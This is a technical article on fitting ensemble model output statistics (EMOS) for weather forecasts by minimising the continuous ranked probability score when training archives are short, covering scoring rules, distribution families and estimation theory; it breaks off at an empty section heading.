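# Fitting ensemble postprocessing models by minimising the CRPS when training years are few

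## Ensemble forecasts, predictive distributions and proper scores

Ensemble postprocessing statistically corrects weather forecasts that consist of many model runs. It turns the runs for one time and place into a probability distribution for a quantity such as the wind speed at an airport at noon tomorrow. Weather centres learn the correction from an archive of past forecasts and the observations that followed. They usually pick a family of distributions, let its parameters depend on the ensemble, and choose the coefficients that give the lowest average penalty over the archive. The most common penalty is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

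### Ensembles and their faults

A numerical weather model computes the future state of the atmosphere from an estimate of its present state. Both the estimate and the model contain errors, and a single run does not show how large the resulting forecast error may be. In 1992 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction therefore began to issue ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same time, run from slightly different starting states or with slightly different model physics. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble now has 51 members and forecasts up to 15 days ahead on a grid with a spacing of about 9 km. In July 2025 ECMWF added a second 51-member ensemble, produced by a machine-learning model. ECMWF (2025) explained at the launch that users gain much more from the range of possible scenarios than from a single forecast,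 however accurate.

The simplest way to use an ensemble is to treat its members as a random sample of what may happen. If 10 of 50 members have wind above 20 m/s, the probability of such wind is 20%. This reading can be tested, because an observation that behaves like one more member is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 positions among m ordered members. It should therefore fall inside the ensemble's range in a fraction (m − 1)/(m + 1) of cases, which is two thirds for five members and 96% for fifty.

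Real ensembles usually fall short of this. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) examined two-day forecasts from a five-member ensemble over the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000. The range that should have held 66.7% of the observations held 53.9% for sea level pressure and only 28.7% for temperature. The problem remains after two decades of model development. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared both ECMWF ensembles with wind measurements at 9,246 stations worldwide in autumn 2025. Both ensembles were strongly underdispersive, meaning that their members lay too close together, and slightly biased. These faults were largest at short lead times and shrank as the members drifted apart.

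Bias arises because all members share one model. If the model makes the ground too smooth, the wind is too strong in every run. Underdispersion arises because the perturbations represent only some of the sources of error, and because a station measures the wind at a point while the model gives a value for a whole grid cell.

The mismatch between point and grid cell affects assessments of ensemble spread. ECMWF's assessment of Cycle 49r1, the model version Kocsis and Baran used, was almost the opposite of theirs. Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, describe its spread in 10-metre wind as excessive, especially over the oceans. The next version cut that spread by 15%. The cut worsened the ensemble's wind scores against station observations, but the two versions scored nearly the same once the ECMWF team allowed for the difference between a point and a grid cell.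 Some of the underdispersion at stations therefore arises because a model on such a grid cannot resolve small-scale variability. A forecast for a particular station still needs that variability, so postprocessing must supply it.

Removing an ensemble's bias does not by itself make its spread reliable. In the Pacific Northwest data, bias correction drew the pressure members closer together, and the share of observations within their range fell from 53.9% to 40.7%. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues issued a full predictive distribution, which gives the probability of any event. Their method, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), uses regression on the ensemble to set the mean and variance of a normal distribution. Its two-thirds prediction intervals contained 65.9% of the pressure observations and 68.6% of the temperatures. For temperature, the average interval more than doubled in width,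 from 2.55 to 5.43 degrees, but in 28% of the pressure forecasts the new interval was narrower than the range of the raw ensemble. The test period had only 39 days, and neighbouring stations share the same weather, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but there is little doubt that the improvement was large.

### Calibration, sharpness and the PIT histogram

Good predictive distributions are calibrated and sharp. They are calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about a fifth of the events given a probability of 20% should happen. Sharpness is how concentrated the distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define the aim of forecasting as maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Issuing the long-term distribution of wind speeds every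 day gives calibrated forecasts, but they are not sharp enough to help much in deciding whether to close a bridge tomorrow.

The standard check of calibration uses the probability integral transform, or PIT. Let F be the predictive distribution function, so that F(t) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than t, and let y be the observation. The PIT value is F(y). If y is a draw from F, and F is continuous, then F(y) is uniform between 0 and 1, and a histogram of PIT values over many forecasts is flat. For a raw ensemble, the rank of the observation among the members serves the same purpose.

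Departures from flatness hint at what is wrong:

- A U shape usually means that the distributions are too narrow. Observations land in the tails too often, and PIT values pile up near 0 and 1.
- A hump in the middle means that the distributions are too wide.
- A slope means bias. Forecasts that run too high give too many small PIT values.

These readings can mislead. A pooled histogram also turns U-shaped if forecasts run too high at some stations and too low at others, even where the spread is right. Kocsis and Baran pooled thousands of stations, so local biases may account for part of the U shape they found. A flat histogram is even less conclusive. In a simulation, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery drew each day's weather from a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean μ changed from day to day. They compared an ideal forecaster, who knew μ, with three inferior ones, and all four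 had practically flat histograms. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, show that an ensemble can pass the usual tests of spread even though its members vary too much or too little from one forecast to the next over the whole period. Tuning an ensemble towards a flat histogram may even make its forecasts worse.

### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule avoids part of this difficulty, because it measures calibration and sharpness together in one number. It assigns a penalty S(F, y) to the forecast F when y occurs. Write S(F, G) for the expected penalty when the observation is a draw from the distribution G. The rule is proper if

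S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G,

and strictly proper if equality holds only when F = G. No forecast then does better on average than the true distribution, and under a strictly proper rule every other forecast does worse. Some authors treat scores as rewards and turn the inequality round.

Plausible scoring rules can fail this condition. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, discuss the linear score, which is the predictive density at the observed value, with higher scores being better. If the truth is a standard normal distribution, forecasting that distribution scores 0.28 on average. A uniform forecast between −0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.38, although more than 60% of outcomes fall outside that interval. Choosing parameters by the linear score would therefore produce distributions that are far too narrow, even with a longer archive.

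Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the study of proper scoring rules to weather forecasting and Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by giving dishonest forecasts. For an event with forecast probability p, the Brier score is (p − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

### The log score and the CRPS

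The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the predictive density f at the observation:

LogS(F, y) = −ln f(y).

The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and minimising it over an archive is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. It depends only on the predictive density at the observed value, so a forecast gets no credit for probability placed nearby. It also requires a density, which a raw ensemble does not have until it is smoothed.

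The CRPS works with the distribution function instead. Its definition is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt,

where the integral runs over all values t, and 1{y ≤ t} is 0 below the observation and 1 from the observation upwards. The score is therefore the integrated squared gap between the predictive distribution function and a step at y.

The same integrand has a second reading. For a fixed threshold t, F(t) is the forecast probability of the event "no higher than t", and the indicator records whether that event happened. The squared difference is the Brier score for the event, so that

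CRPS(F, y) = ∫ BS(t) dt,

with BS(t) as the Brier score at threshold t. Every threshold enters with equal weight, whether it marks a light breeze or a gale. The threshold-weighted CRPS changes this by integrating only over values above a chosen threshold.

If F has a finite mean, there is a third form:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X'|,

where X and X' are independent draws from F. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the observation. The second gives back half the average distance between two draws from the forecast, without which a forecaster would always do best to issue a single value. This form also yields a direct formula for an ensemble with members x₁, …, xₘ, which Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give along with faster equivalents: the mean of |xᵢ − y| minus half the mean of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all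 m² pairs. For members at 8, 10 and 12 and an observation of 13, the two parts are 3 and 0.89, and the score is 2.11.

The CRPS has the same unit as the observation, so a wind speed forecast has a CRPS in metres per second. If the forecast is a single value x, then X and X' both equal x, the second term vanishes, and the score is the absolute error |x − y|. This lets us compare single-valued and probabilistic forecasts on the same scale.

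A short calculation shows why the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. Let the true distribution function be G. At threshold t the expected Brier score is

(F(t) − G(t))² + G(t)(1 − G(t)).

The second part is the same for every forecaster. Integrated over t, the first part is how much worse the expected score is when F is issued instead of G, and it is zero only if F and G are the same.

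Both scores can distinguish between the four forecasters whose PIT histograms look alike. The table gives the results from Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery for 10,000 simulated cases.

| Forecaster | Forecast on a day with mean μ | Mean width of 90% intervals | Mean log score | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | normal, mean μ, variance 1 | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | mean off by ½ either way, or variance 1.69, at random | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
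| Unfocused | even mixture of the ideal forecast and a copy shifted by 1 either way | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | normal, mean 0, variance 2, every day | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Here the two scores rank the forecasts in the same order, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data.

Kocsis and Baran compared two ECMWF ensembles, one of them a machine-learning ensemble, with wind observations at stations. At every lead time, both raw ensembles had a worse CRPS than a forecast made up of the last 50 observations at the same station. After postprocessing, both beat that reference up to day 11. The machine-learning ensemble had been trained by minimising a CRPS-based loss, but on gridded data, and a low CRPS against one kind of target does not guarantee calibration against another.

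### A worked example

Take a normal forecast with mean μ = 10 and standard deviation σ = 2, say in metres per second, and an observation of 13. The standardised error is z = (13 − 10)/2 = 1.5, and the PIT value is Φ(1.5) = 0.933, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a normal forecast the CRPS has the closed form

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

with φ as the standard normal density. The three terms in the bracket are 1.300, 0.259 and 0.564, which gives 2 × (1.300 + 0.259 − 0.564) ≈ 1.99 m/s. A single-valued forecast of 10 would have scored 3. The log score is

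½ ln(2πσ²) + z²/2 = 1.612 + 1.125 ≈ 2.74.

Moving the observation while the forecast stays the same brings out how the scores differ:

| Observation | z | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| 13 | 1.5 | 1.99 | 2.74 |
| 16 | 3 | 4.87 | 6.11 |
| 19 | 4.5 | 7.87 | 11.74 |

Far from the centre of the predictive distribution, the CRPS grows in proportion to the error, while the log score grows in proportion to the squared error. A single outlier can therefore dominate a sum of log scores, which is why Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues preferred the CRPS.

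If the observation stays at 13 and only the spread changes, the CRPS is 2.44 for σ = 1 and 1.79 for σ = 4, so this observation favours the widest of the three forecasts. It is weak evidence about the right spread, since a single large error can occur under any of them. Choosing the spread reliably requires averaging the CRPS over many cases.

### The short archive

Archives of forecasts from one unchanged model are short because centres keep improving their models. ECMWF's *Detailed model description* lists twelve new versions between May 2015 and May 2026, about one a year. An upgrade can change the errors that postprocessing corrects, as the 15% cut in wind spread did. Archives from machine-learning models are also short so far. ECMWF replaced the first operational version of its machine-learning ensemble in May 2026, after less than a year. Kocsis and Baran had five months of its forecasts.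 They fitted their models on the latest 60 days because 30 days gave unstable results for lead times beyond ten days.

Centres can lengthen the record by running the current model on past dates, but these runs may have fewer members than the live forecast. ECMWF's sub-seasonal reforecasts, for instance, cover the past 20 years with 11 members, against 101 in the live forecast. Where no such runs exist, the archive may hold only two or three years. Three years provide about a thousand daily cases per station. A wind speed that occurs on one day in a hundred appears in about eleven of them, and several of the eleven may belong to the same storm. What can a fit learn from so short an archive about ordinary weather and about damaging winds?

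## How an EMOS model is fitted by minimising the CRPS

What a short archive can teach depends partly on how many coefficients it has to determine. In the EMOS model that Gneiting and colleagues introduced, the number grows with the size of the ensemble. If the members are X₁, …, Xₘ and their variance is S², the predictive distribution is normal with

mean μ = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ and variance σ² = c + dS².

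The intercept a and the weights b₁, …, bₘ correct bias and give the more useful members more influence. The coefficients c and d, which cannot be negative, convert the ensemble's spread into forecast uncertainty. The forecast variance is larger on days when the members disagree more, unless d = 0, in which case it is the same every day, as in ordinary regression. A five-member ensemble needs eight coefficients.

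### From training data to coefficients

Suppose the archive holds k past cases. Any trial set of coefficients gives case i a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and so a standardised error zᵢ = (yᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, where yᵢ is the observation. The closed-form CRPS of a normal distribution turns the average score over the archive into an explicit function of the coefficients:

mean CRPS = (1/k) Σ σᵢ [ zᵢ(2Φ(zᵢ) − 1) + 2φ(zᵢ) − 1/√π ].

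During fitting, the forecasts and observations are constants and the coefficients are variables. Gneiting and colleagues pooled data from the latest 40 days across all stations in the Pacific Northwest, which gave roughly 6,300 cases for sea level pressure.

The derivatives of this function show how each observation affects the fit. For a single case, the derivative of the CRPS is 1 − 2Φ(z) with respect to μ and 2φ(z) − 1/√π with respect to σ. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the intercept a is zero, so the PIT values Φ(zᵢ) of the training data average exactly one half. The derivative with respect to σ changes sign at |z| = 0.83. An observation less than 0.83 standard deviations from the mean therefore moves the fit towards a narrower distribution, and one further out moves it towards a wider one. The effect of distant observations is limited because the derivative with respect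 to σ never falls below −1/√π ≈ −0.56.

No formula gives the best coefficients directly, so a computer has to search for them. Gneiting and colleagues used the Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno (BFGS) algorithm, a standard method for smooth functions. It starts from a guess, computes the slopes of the score there and moves in a direction that lowers the score. It also estimates the curvature from how the slopes change between steps, which helps it choose the next direction and step length. It stops when further steps barely lower the score.

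An unrestricted search could make d negative, which could make the variance negative. Gneiting and colleagues therefore wrote d = δ² and searched over δ. They report no such problem with c. With this substitution, the slope of the CRPS with respect to δ is always zero at δ = 0, so a search that starts there leaves d at zero even if the spread is informative.

Starting values also matter because BFGS stops where no small step improves the score, even though a lower minimum may exist elsewhere. Gneiting and colleagues warn that the solution can depend on the initial values, though values based on past experience usually worked well for them. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, choose starting values more systematically. They first run an ordinary linear regression and use its coefficients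 as starting values for the location. They use the logarithm of the regression's standard error for the intercept of the scale and start all other scale coefficients at zero, which causes no problem because their model contains no squared coefficient. If BFGS fails, their program switches to the Nelder–Mead method, which compares values of the function and needs no slopes.

### Correlated members and EMOS+

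The weights b₁, …, bₘ often come out negative because the members' forecasts are correlated. Taken literally, a negative weight means that the predicted pressure falls when that member's forecast rises and the others stay the same. Suppose two forecasts have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and all variables are on a common scale. If their correlations with the observations are 0.90 and 0.86, least squares gives them weights of 0.85 and 0.05. If the second correlation is 0.85 instead, the weights become 0.95 and −0.05. A few days of different weather can change the correlation by 0.01, which is enough to flip the sign. The two sets of weights still give similar forecasts, because the members rarely differ much.

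The Pacific Northwest ensemble consisted of five runs of one regional model, each with initial and boundary conditions from a different source. Three of them (AVN, ETA and NGM) took their starting conditions from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, and within this group the correlations ran from 0.93 to 0.97. Gneiting and colleagues proposed a variant called EMOS+, which allows no negative weights. It works as follows:

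1. Fit the ordinary EMOS model.
2. If any weights are negative, set them to zero and drop those members.
3. Recompute the ensemble variance from the members that remain, and minimise the CRPS again.
4. Repeat until no weight is negative.

The table follows these steps for a two-day pressure forecast issued on 25 May 2000 for Hope Airport in British Columbia.

| Coefficient | EMOS | Without ETA | EMOS+ |
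|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept a | 135.61 | 143.23 | 130.34 |
| Weight of AVN | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Weight of GEM | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Weight of ETA | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of NGM | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Weight of NOGAPS | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Variance coefficient c | 5.74 | 5.81 | 5.88 |
| Variance coefficient d | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Removing ETA made the weight of NGM negative, so NGM had to be removed too. That left one of the three related runs and the two that used Canadian and US Navy analyses.

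Since d is practically zero, the forecast's standard deviation is √5.74, or about 2.4 millibars, whatever the ensemble spread. The two-thirds interval ran from 1007.3 to 1011.9 millibars, while the raw members ranged from 1003.7 to 1016.8. In the 40 training days, the correlation between the ensemble variance and the squared error of the ensemble mean was only 0.11, against 0.33 over the whole half-year. With so little evidence that a wide ensemble meant a large error, the fit gave the spread almost no weight.

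EMOS and EMOS+ forecast equally well in this experiment, but the coefficients of EMOS+ are easier to interpret. Over the test period, d was mostly negligible in EMOS but mostly positive in EMOS+, which led Gneiting and colleagues to suggest that near-duplicate members can hide a real link between spread and error. A member can also be accurate and still get zero weight. If A and B are the two most accurate members but nearly identical, a less accurate member C with independent errors may add more to A than B does.

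### Exchangeable members and link functions

Many ensembles give no reason for separate weights. Where random perturbations produce the members, member 7 today shares nothing with member 7 tomorrow except its number. Such members are exchangeable, and the mean then depends only on the ensemble mean X̄:

μ = a + bX̄, σ² = c + dS².

This form has four coefficients, however large the ensemble. Giving equal weights to the members of the Pacific Northwest ensemble, which did differ, made the scores up to 7% worse. In a mixed ensemble, each group of exchangeable members can share one weight. Baran and Lerch (2017), in *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, do this for a Hungarian ensemble with one unperturbed run and ten exchangeable ones, which reduces the number of coefficients from fourteen to five.

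Current work varies the link functions, the formulas that connect the ensemble to the parameters of the distribution. Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, sets μ = a + b²X̄ and σ = c² + d²S, where the squares keep the weight and the standard deviation from turning negative. Others take the logarithm of σ. Jordan and colleagues illustrate this with

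ln σ = b₀ + b₁ ln S,

which is the same as σ = e^(b₀) S^(b₁). The standard deviation is then positive for any values of b₀ and b₁, and the search needs no constraints. A value of b₁ = 1 makes the forecast uncertainty proportional to the spread, and b₁ = 0 makes it constant.

Wessel and colleagues use S rather than ln S on the right-hand side, so each extra unit of spread multiplies σ by a fixed factor. In principle this makes the forecasts for very wide ensembles much wider, but the choice made no difference to performance in their data. Wang, Zhang and Hou (2026), in *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records*, use both kinds of link for daily maximum temperature. They use the logarithmic link when the coefficients stay fixed, and squared coefficients when they refit the model every day.

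### Wind speed

A normal distribution gives some probability to negative wind speeds. The usual remedy is to truncate it at zero, by removing the part below zero and rescaling the rest to a total probability of one. For μ = 2 and σ = 2, in metres per second, 16% of the normal distribution lies below zero. Truncation raises the mean from 2 to about 2.6, so μ is a location parameter and no longer the mean. For μ = 10 and σ = 2, truncation changes almost nothing.

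With z = (y − μ)/σ and p = Φ(μ/σ), the CRPS of the truncated normal is

CRPS = (σ/p²) [ zp(2Φ(z) + p − 2) + 2pφ(z) − Φ(√2 μ/σ)/√π ].

If p is close to 1, this reduces to the formula for the normal distribution. For μ = σ = 2 m/s and an observation of 5 m/s, the CRPS is 1.67 m/s, compared with 1.99 m/s without truncation. The remaining steps are unchanged: linking μ and σ to the ensemble, averaging the CRPS over the archive, and minimising that average.

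Other families for wind differ mainly in their tails. Three common ones also have a closed-form CRPS:

- The **truncated logistic** has heavier tails than the truncated normal. Let s be its scale, and let p₀ and q be the untruncated logistic distribution function at 0 and at y. Then CRPS = (y − μ)(2q − 1 − p₀)/(1 − p₀) + s[ ln(1 − p₀) − (1 + 2 ln(1 − q) + 2q ln(q/(1 − q)))/(1 − p₀) − p₀² ln p₀/(1 − p₀)² ].
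- The **gamma** distribution is skewed to the right. With shape α, rate β, distribution function F_α and beta function B, CRPS = y(2F_α(y) − 1) − (α/β)(2F_(α+1)(y) − 1) − 1/(βB(½, α)).
- The **log-normal** also has a long right tail. If ln y has mean μ and standard deviation σ, CRPS = y(2F(y) − 1) − 2e^(μ+σ²/2) [ Φ((ln y − μ − σ²)/σ) + Φ(σ/√2) − 1 ].

The choice of distribution family has little effect on the mean CRPS. Scheuerer and Möller (2015), in *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting on a grid based on ensemble model output*, compared three families on a year of forecasts for 286 German stations. With 70 training days, the mean CRPS for noon winds was 0.683 m/s with gamma distributions, 0.680 with truncated normals and 0.676 with truncated logistics, against 0.960 for the raw ensemble. The PIT histograms differed more clearly. Those for the truncated logistic were almost flat, while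 the gamma gave too little probability to low speeds. The upper tail of the truncated normal was somewhat too light, so it understated the chance of strong wind even though its mean CRPS was close to the best.

### Precipitation

Rainfall needs a distribution that gives a positive probability to exactly zero and has a long right tail. Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, takes the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, whose distribution function is

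G(y) = exp( −[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) ) for ξ ≠ 0,

where the shape parameter ξ controls the tail, which is heavy if ξ is positive. Scheuerer censors this distribution at zero. Truncation would discard the probability below zero, but censoring moves it onto zero itself, so the forecast probability of a dry period is G(0).

Raising σ at a fixed μ would shift the whole distribution to the right. Scheuerer therefore links the mean m of the uncensored distribution to the ensemble instead of μ:

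m = α₀ + α₁X̄ + α₂P₀, σ = β₀ + β₁MD.

Here P₀ is the fraction of members without rain, and MD is the average absolute difference between pairs of members. With ξ, which is the same for all forecasts, the model has six parameters. Writing p₀ = G(0), q = G(y) and Γₗ for the lower incomplete gamma function, its CRPS for ξ ≠ 0 is

(μ − y)(1 − 2q) + μp₀² − (2σ/ξ)[1 − q − Γₗ(1 − ξ, −ln q)] + (σ/ξ)[1 − p₀² − 2^ξ Γₗ(1 − ξ, −2 ln p₀)].

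The formula is numerically delicate near ξ = 0, where Scheuerer interpolates between a small negative and a small positive value of ξ.

Scheuerer refitted the model each day to the preceding 30 days of data from all German rain gauges in the study. Some coefficients varied implausibly from day to day. The weight α₁ of the ensemble mean was fairly stable because the CRPS depends on it strongly, but α₂ was much more erratic because changing it hardly affects the CRPS. Scheuerer therefore started each minimisation from the previous day's coefficients and stopped after a single BFGS step. The coefficients then varied much more smoothly, and the forecasts scored slightly better on new data even though the CRPS on the training data was not fully minimised. The coefficients at the exact minimum for 30 days of data had evidently fitted a good deal of noise.

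### When the CRPS has no closed form

The search evaluates the mean CRPS repeatedly. With four coefficients, 1,000 cases and 50 steps, it needs a few hundred thousand CRPS values if it estimates slopes by changing each coefficient slightly. A formula for the CRPS makes these values quick to compute. Jordan and colleagues' software provides formulas for more than twenty families of distributions. It also provides the slopes for the normal, logistic and Student's t families, including their truncated and censored versions.

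The CRPS can be hard to minimise even when there is a formula for it. The GEV distribution has such a formula, but *Comparison of nonhomogeneous regression models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2013) reports that maximum likelihood fits this distribution more stably. One likely reason is that the CRPS changes less sharply with the shape parameter than the likelihood does, as *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions with an application to probabilistic peak* (2012) found in a study of peak winds. This makes it harder to locate the shape value that minimises the CRPS.

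When the CRPS has no exact formula, a program can compute the integral numerically with very little error. In an economic example in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016), the largest error was 8 × 10⁻⁸. Numerical integration can even be faster than an exact formula. The formula for a mixture of normals sums over all pairs of components, and for 40,000 components it took about two minutes, while integration took less than 1.5 seconds. Fitting a model, however, requires computing the integral again for every case at every step. Baran and Lerch considered this too computationally demanding for a mixture of a truncated normal and a log-normal, so they estimated the mixture by maximum likelihood. It had the best mean CRPS on both of their wind data sets. In the western United States, for example, it scored 1.100 m/s, against 1.114 and 1.113 for the two component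 distributions used alone. Since they fitted those two models by minimum CRPS, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the distribution.

The CRPS can also be estimated by sampling, with averages over random draws from the forecast replacing the two expectations in E|X − y| − ½E|X − X'|. *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) does this for weighted versions of the CRPS, few of which have a formula. *COBASE* (2025) also reports fitting EMOS with the sample version of the score. The estimate is accurate when the sample is large. For a normal forecast with mean 2 and standard deviation 3 and an observation of 0, Jordan and colleagues obtained 1.216 from 10,000 draws, compared with the exact value of 1.214.

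Estimating the CRPS from a small number of random draws introduces noise and bias. If every evaluation uses fresh draws, the mean score fluctuates even when the coefficients stay the same, which makes slopes estimated from small changes in the coefficients useless. Reusing the same underlying random numbers avoids this problem. The bias comes from the second expectation, because an average over all m² pairs of draws includes the m pairs of a draw with itself, whose difference is zero. The sample score therefore exceeds the true one on average, and by more for wider forecasts. For normally distributed data, minimising the sample score gives a standard deviation about 17% too small with 10 draws per case and about 4% too small with 50. Dividing the sum over pairs by m(m − 1) instead of m² removes this bias.

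### Counting the coefficients

The number of coefficients rises quickly when a model uses more than the ensemble mean and spread. Wessel and colleagues add a sine and a cosine of the day of the year to both location and scale, which doubles the number from four to eight. Hakvoort and colleagues work from a single model run and link both parameters to five weather variables, which takes twelve coefficients, or thirteen for a GEV, whose shape parameter is also fitted. An ensemble with twelve exchangeable groups takes fifteen in *Similarity-based semi-local estimation of EMOS models* (2015).

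| Model | Coefficients for location | Coefficients for scale and shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean and variance only | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Censored GEV for precipitation | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Five distinct members | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Ensemble mean and spread with annual cycle | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Five weather variables | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Twelve exchangeable groups | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| Twenty distinct members | 21 | 2 | 23 |

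The last row is for the German wind ensemble. Scheuerer and Möller consider it prohibitive to fit all 23 coefficients separately at each station, even with 100 days of data, which would leave about four cases per coefficient. They estimate only three numbers at each station and fit the remaining coefficients to data from all stations together. Forecasting two quantities jointly also requires many coefficients. The model in *Bivariate ensemble model output statistics approach for joint forecasting of wind speed* (2015) needs at least 14 for wind speed and temperature.

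Three years of daily forecasts at one station provide about 270 cases per coefficient for the simplest model and 48 for the largest. These figures overstate the amount of independent data, because consecutive days often have the same weather. They also don't measure how well the data constrain each coefficient. In Scheuerer's rainfall model, the same data can determine one coefficient well and leave another almost unconstrained.

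## What estimation theory guarantees, and how precise the estimates are

Minimum CRPS estimation is a form of M-estimation, which chooses parameters by minimising an average over the data, as least squares and maximum likelihood do. The theory of M-estimation gives standard errors for the coefficients of an EMOS model and shows how much errors in the coefficients worsen the forecasts. The usual results assume independent training cases, and comparisons between scores usually assume that the model is correct. Weather data violate both assumptions, so actual errors tend to be larger than the theory implies.

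### The sandwich formula

Let θ stand for all the coefficients and θ₀ for their true values. Let s(y, θ) be the gradient of the score, which is the list of its derivatives with respect to the coefficients. The fitted coefficients θ̂ solve

Σ s(yᵢ, θ̂) = 0,

where the sum runs over the n training cases. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, show that a proper score makes this equation correct on average. The expected score is lowest at θ₀, so the expected gradient there is zero. This holds for every proper score and every sufficiently smooth model. Estimation error arises because the average gradient over a finite archive, s̄, is not exactly zero at θ₀.

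The size of the error also depends on how sharply the expected score curves. Write H for the matrix of its second derivatives at θ₀, and J for the covariance matrix of the gradient in a single case. In a large archive, θ̂ lies close to θ₀ and the gradient is nearly linear between them, so

0 ≈ s̄ + H(θ̂ − θ₀), which gives θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ −H⁻¹s̄.

With n independent cases, s̄ has covariance J/n. The covariance of the estimates is therefore approximately

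H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n.

This is called the sandwich formula because J sits between two copies of H⁻¹. The estimates are precise if the gradient varies little from case to case and the expected score rises steeply away from θ₀. Standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many cases.

For the CRPS, both matrices follow from the distribution function F. Let Ḟ(t) be the vector of derivatives of F(t) with respect to the coefficients. Yuen and Stoev (2013), in *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models*, derive

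H = 2 ∫ Ḟ(t) Ḟ(t)ᵀ dt,

J = 4 ∬ [F(min(t₁, t₂)) − F(t₁)F(t₂)] Ḟ(t₁) Ḟ(t₂)ᵀ dt₁ dt₂.

The square bracket is the covariance between the events "no higher than t₁" and "no higher than t₂". (The preprint's statement of the result has t₁ in the last factor by mistake, but its proof has the correct t₂.)

For the log score, the two matrices are equal if the model is correct. The gradient is s = −∂ ln f/∂θ, so ∂f/∂θ = −s f. Differentiating the identity ∫ s f dy = 0 with respect to θ gives E[∂s/∂θ] − E[s sᵀ] = 0, or H = J. The sandwich formula then reduces to H⁻¹/n, where H is the Fisher information matrix. By a classical result, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller covariance in large samples. The efficiency of another estimator is therefore defined relative to maximum likelihood, as the maximum likelihood variance divided by that estimator's variance. An efficiency of 0.8 means that maximum likelihood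 achieves the same precision with 80% of the data.

Because H and J differ under the CRPS, computing error bars requires estimates of both. Many optimisation programs return the second derivatives at the minimum, and under maximum likelihood their inverse estimates the covariance. Under the CRPS it does not, as the units show. For the mean of a wind speed, H⁻¹/n is in m s⁻¹, while a variance is in m² s⁻². J can be estimated by averaging s sᵀ over the training cases.

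### When the formula applies

Yuen and Stoev prove that the minimum CRPS estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to θ₀ as n grows, under these conditions:

- The cases are independent draws from the model, and θ₀ lies inside a bounded parameter set and not on its edge.
- Different coefficients give different distributions.
- The integral of 1 − F(t) over all t is finite, even if each t has its own worst-case coefficients near θ₀.
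- The expected score changes continuously with the coefficients.

If F is also twice continuously differentiable in the coefficients, its derivatives have finite integrals over t, and H is invertible, the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, with the sandwich covariance.

The integral condition suits wind speed and rainfall, which cannot be negative. It rules out the normal distribution under the ordinary CRPS, because 1 − F(t) approaches 1 as t → −∞ and the integral diverges. The proof needs this condition, but *Consistency of M-estimators for non-identically distributed data* (Bücher, Segers and Staud, 2025) proves consistency without it, under a moment condition that normal distributions meet.

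The conditions on the parameter set and on H can fail in EMOS. If the ensemble spread has no predictive value, the true variance coefficient d is 0, on the edge of the permitted range. The estimate of d is then exactly zero in about half of large samples, so the normal approximation fails. Writing d = δ² does not help, because H then has no inverse at δ = 0. Gneiting and colleagues' pressure model for Hope Airport is probably an example, since its estimate of d was 0.00.

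Estimation theory requires that different coefficients give different distributions, and near-duplicate members nearly violate this requirement. If the forecasts of two members have correlation r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if the members were uncorrelated. For r = 0.95 the factor is about 10, so the standard error is more than three times as large.

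### The normal distribution worked out

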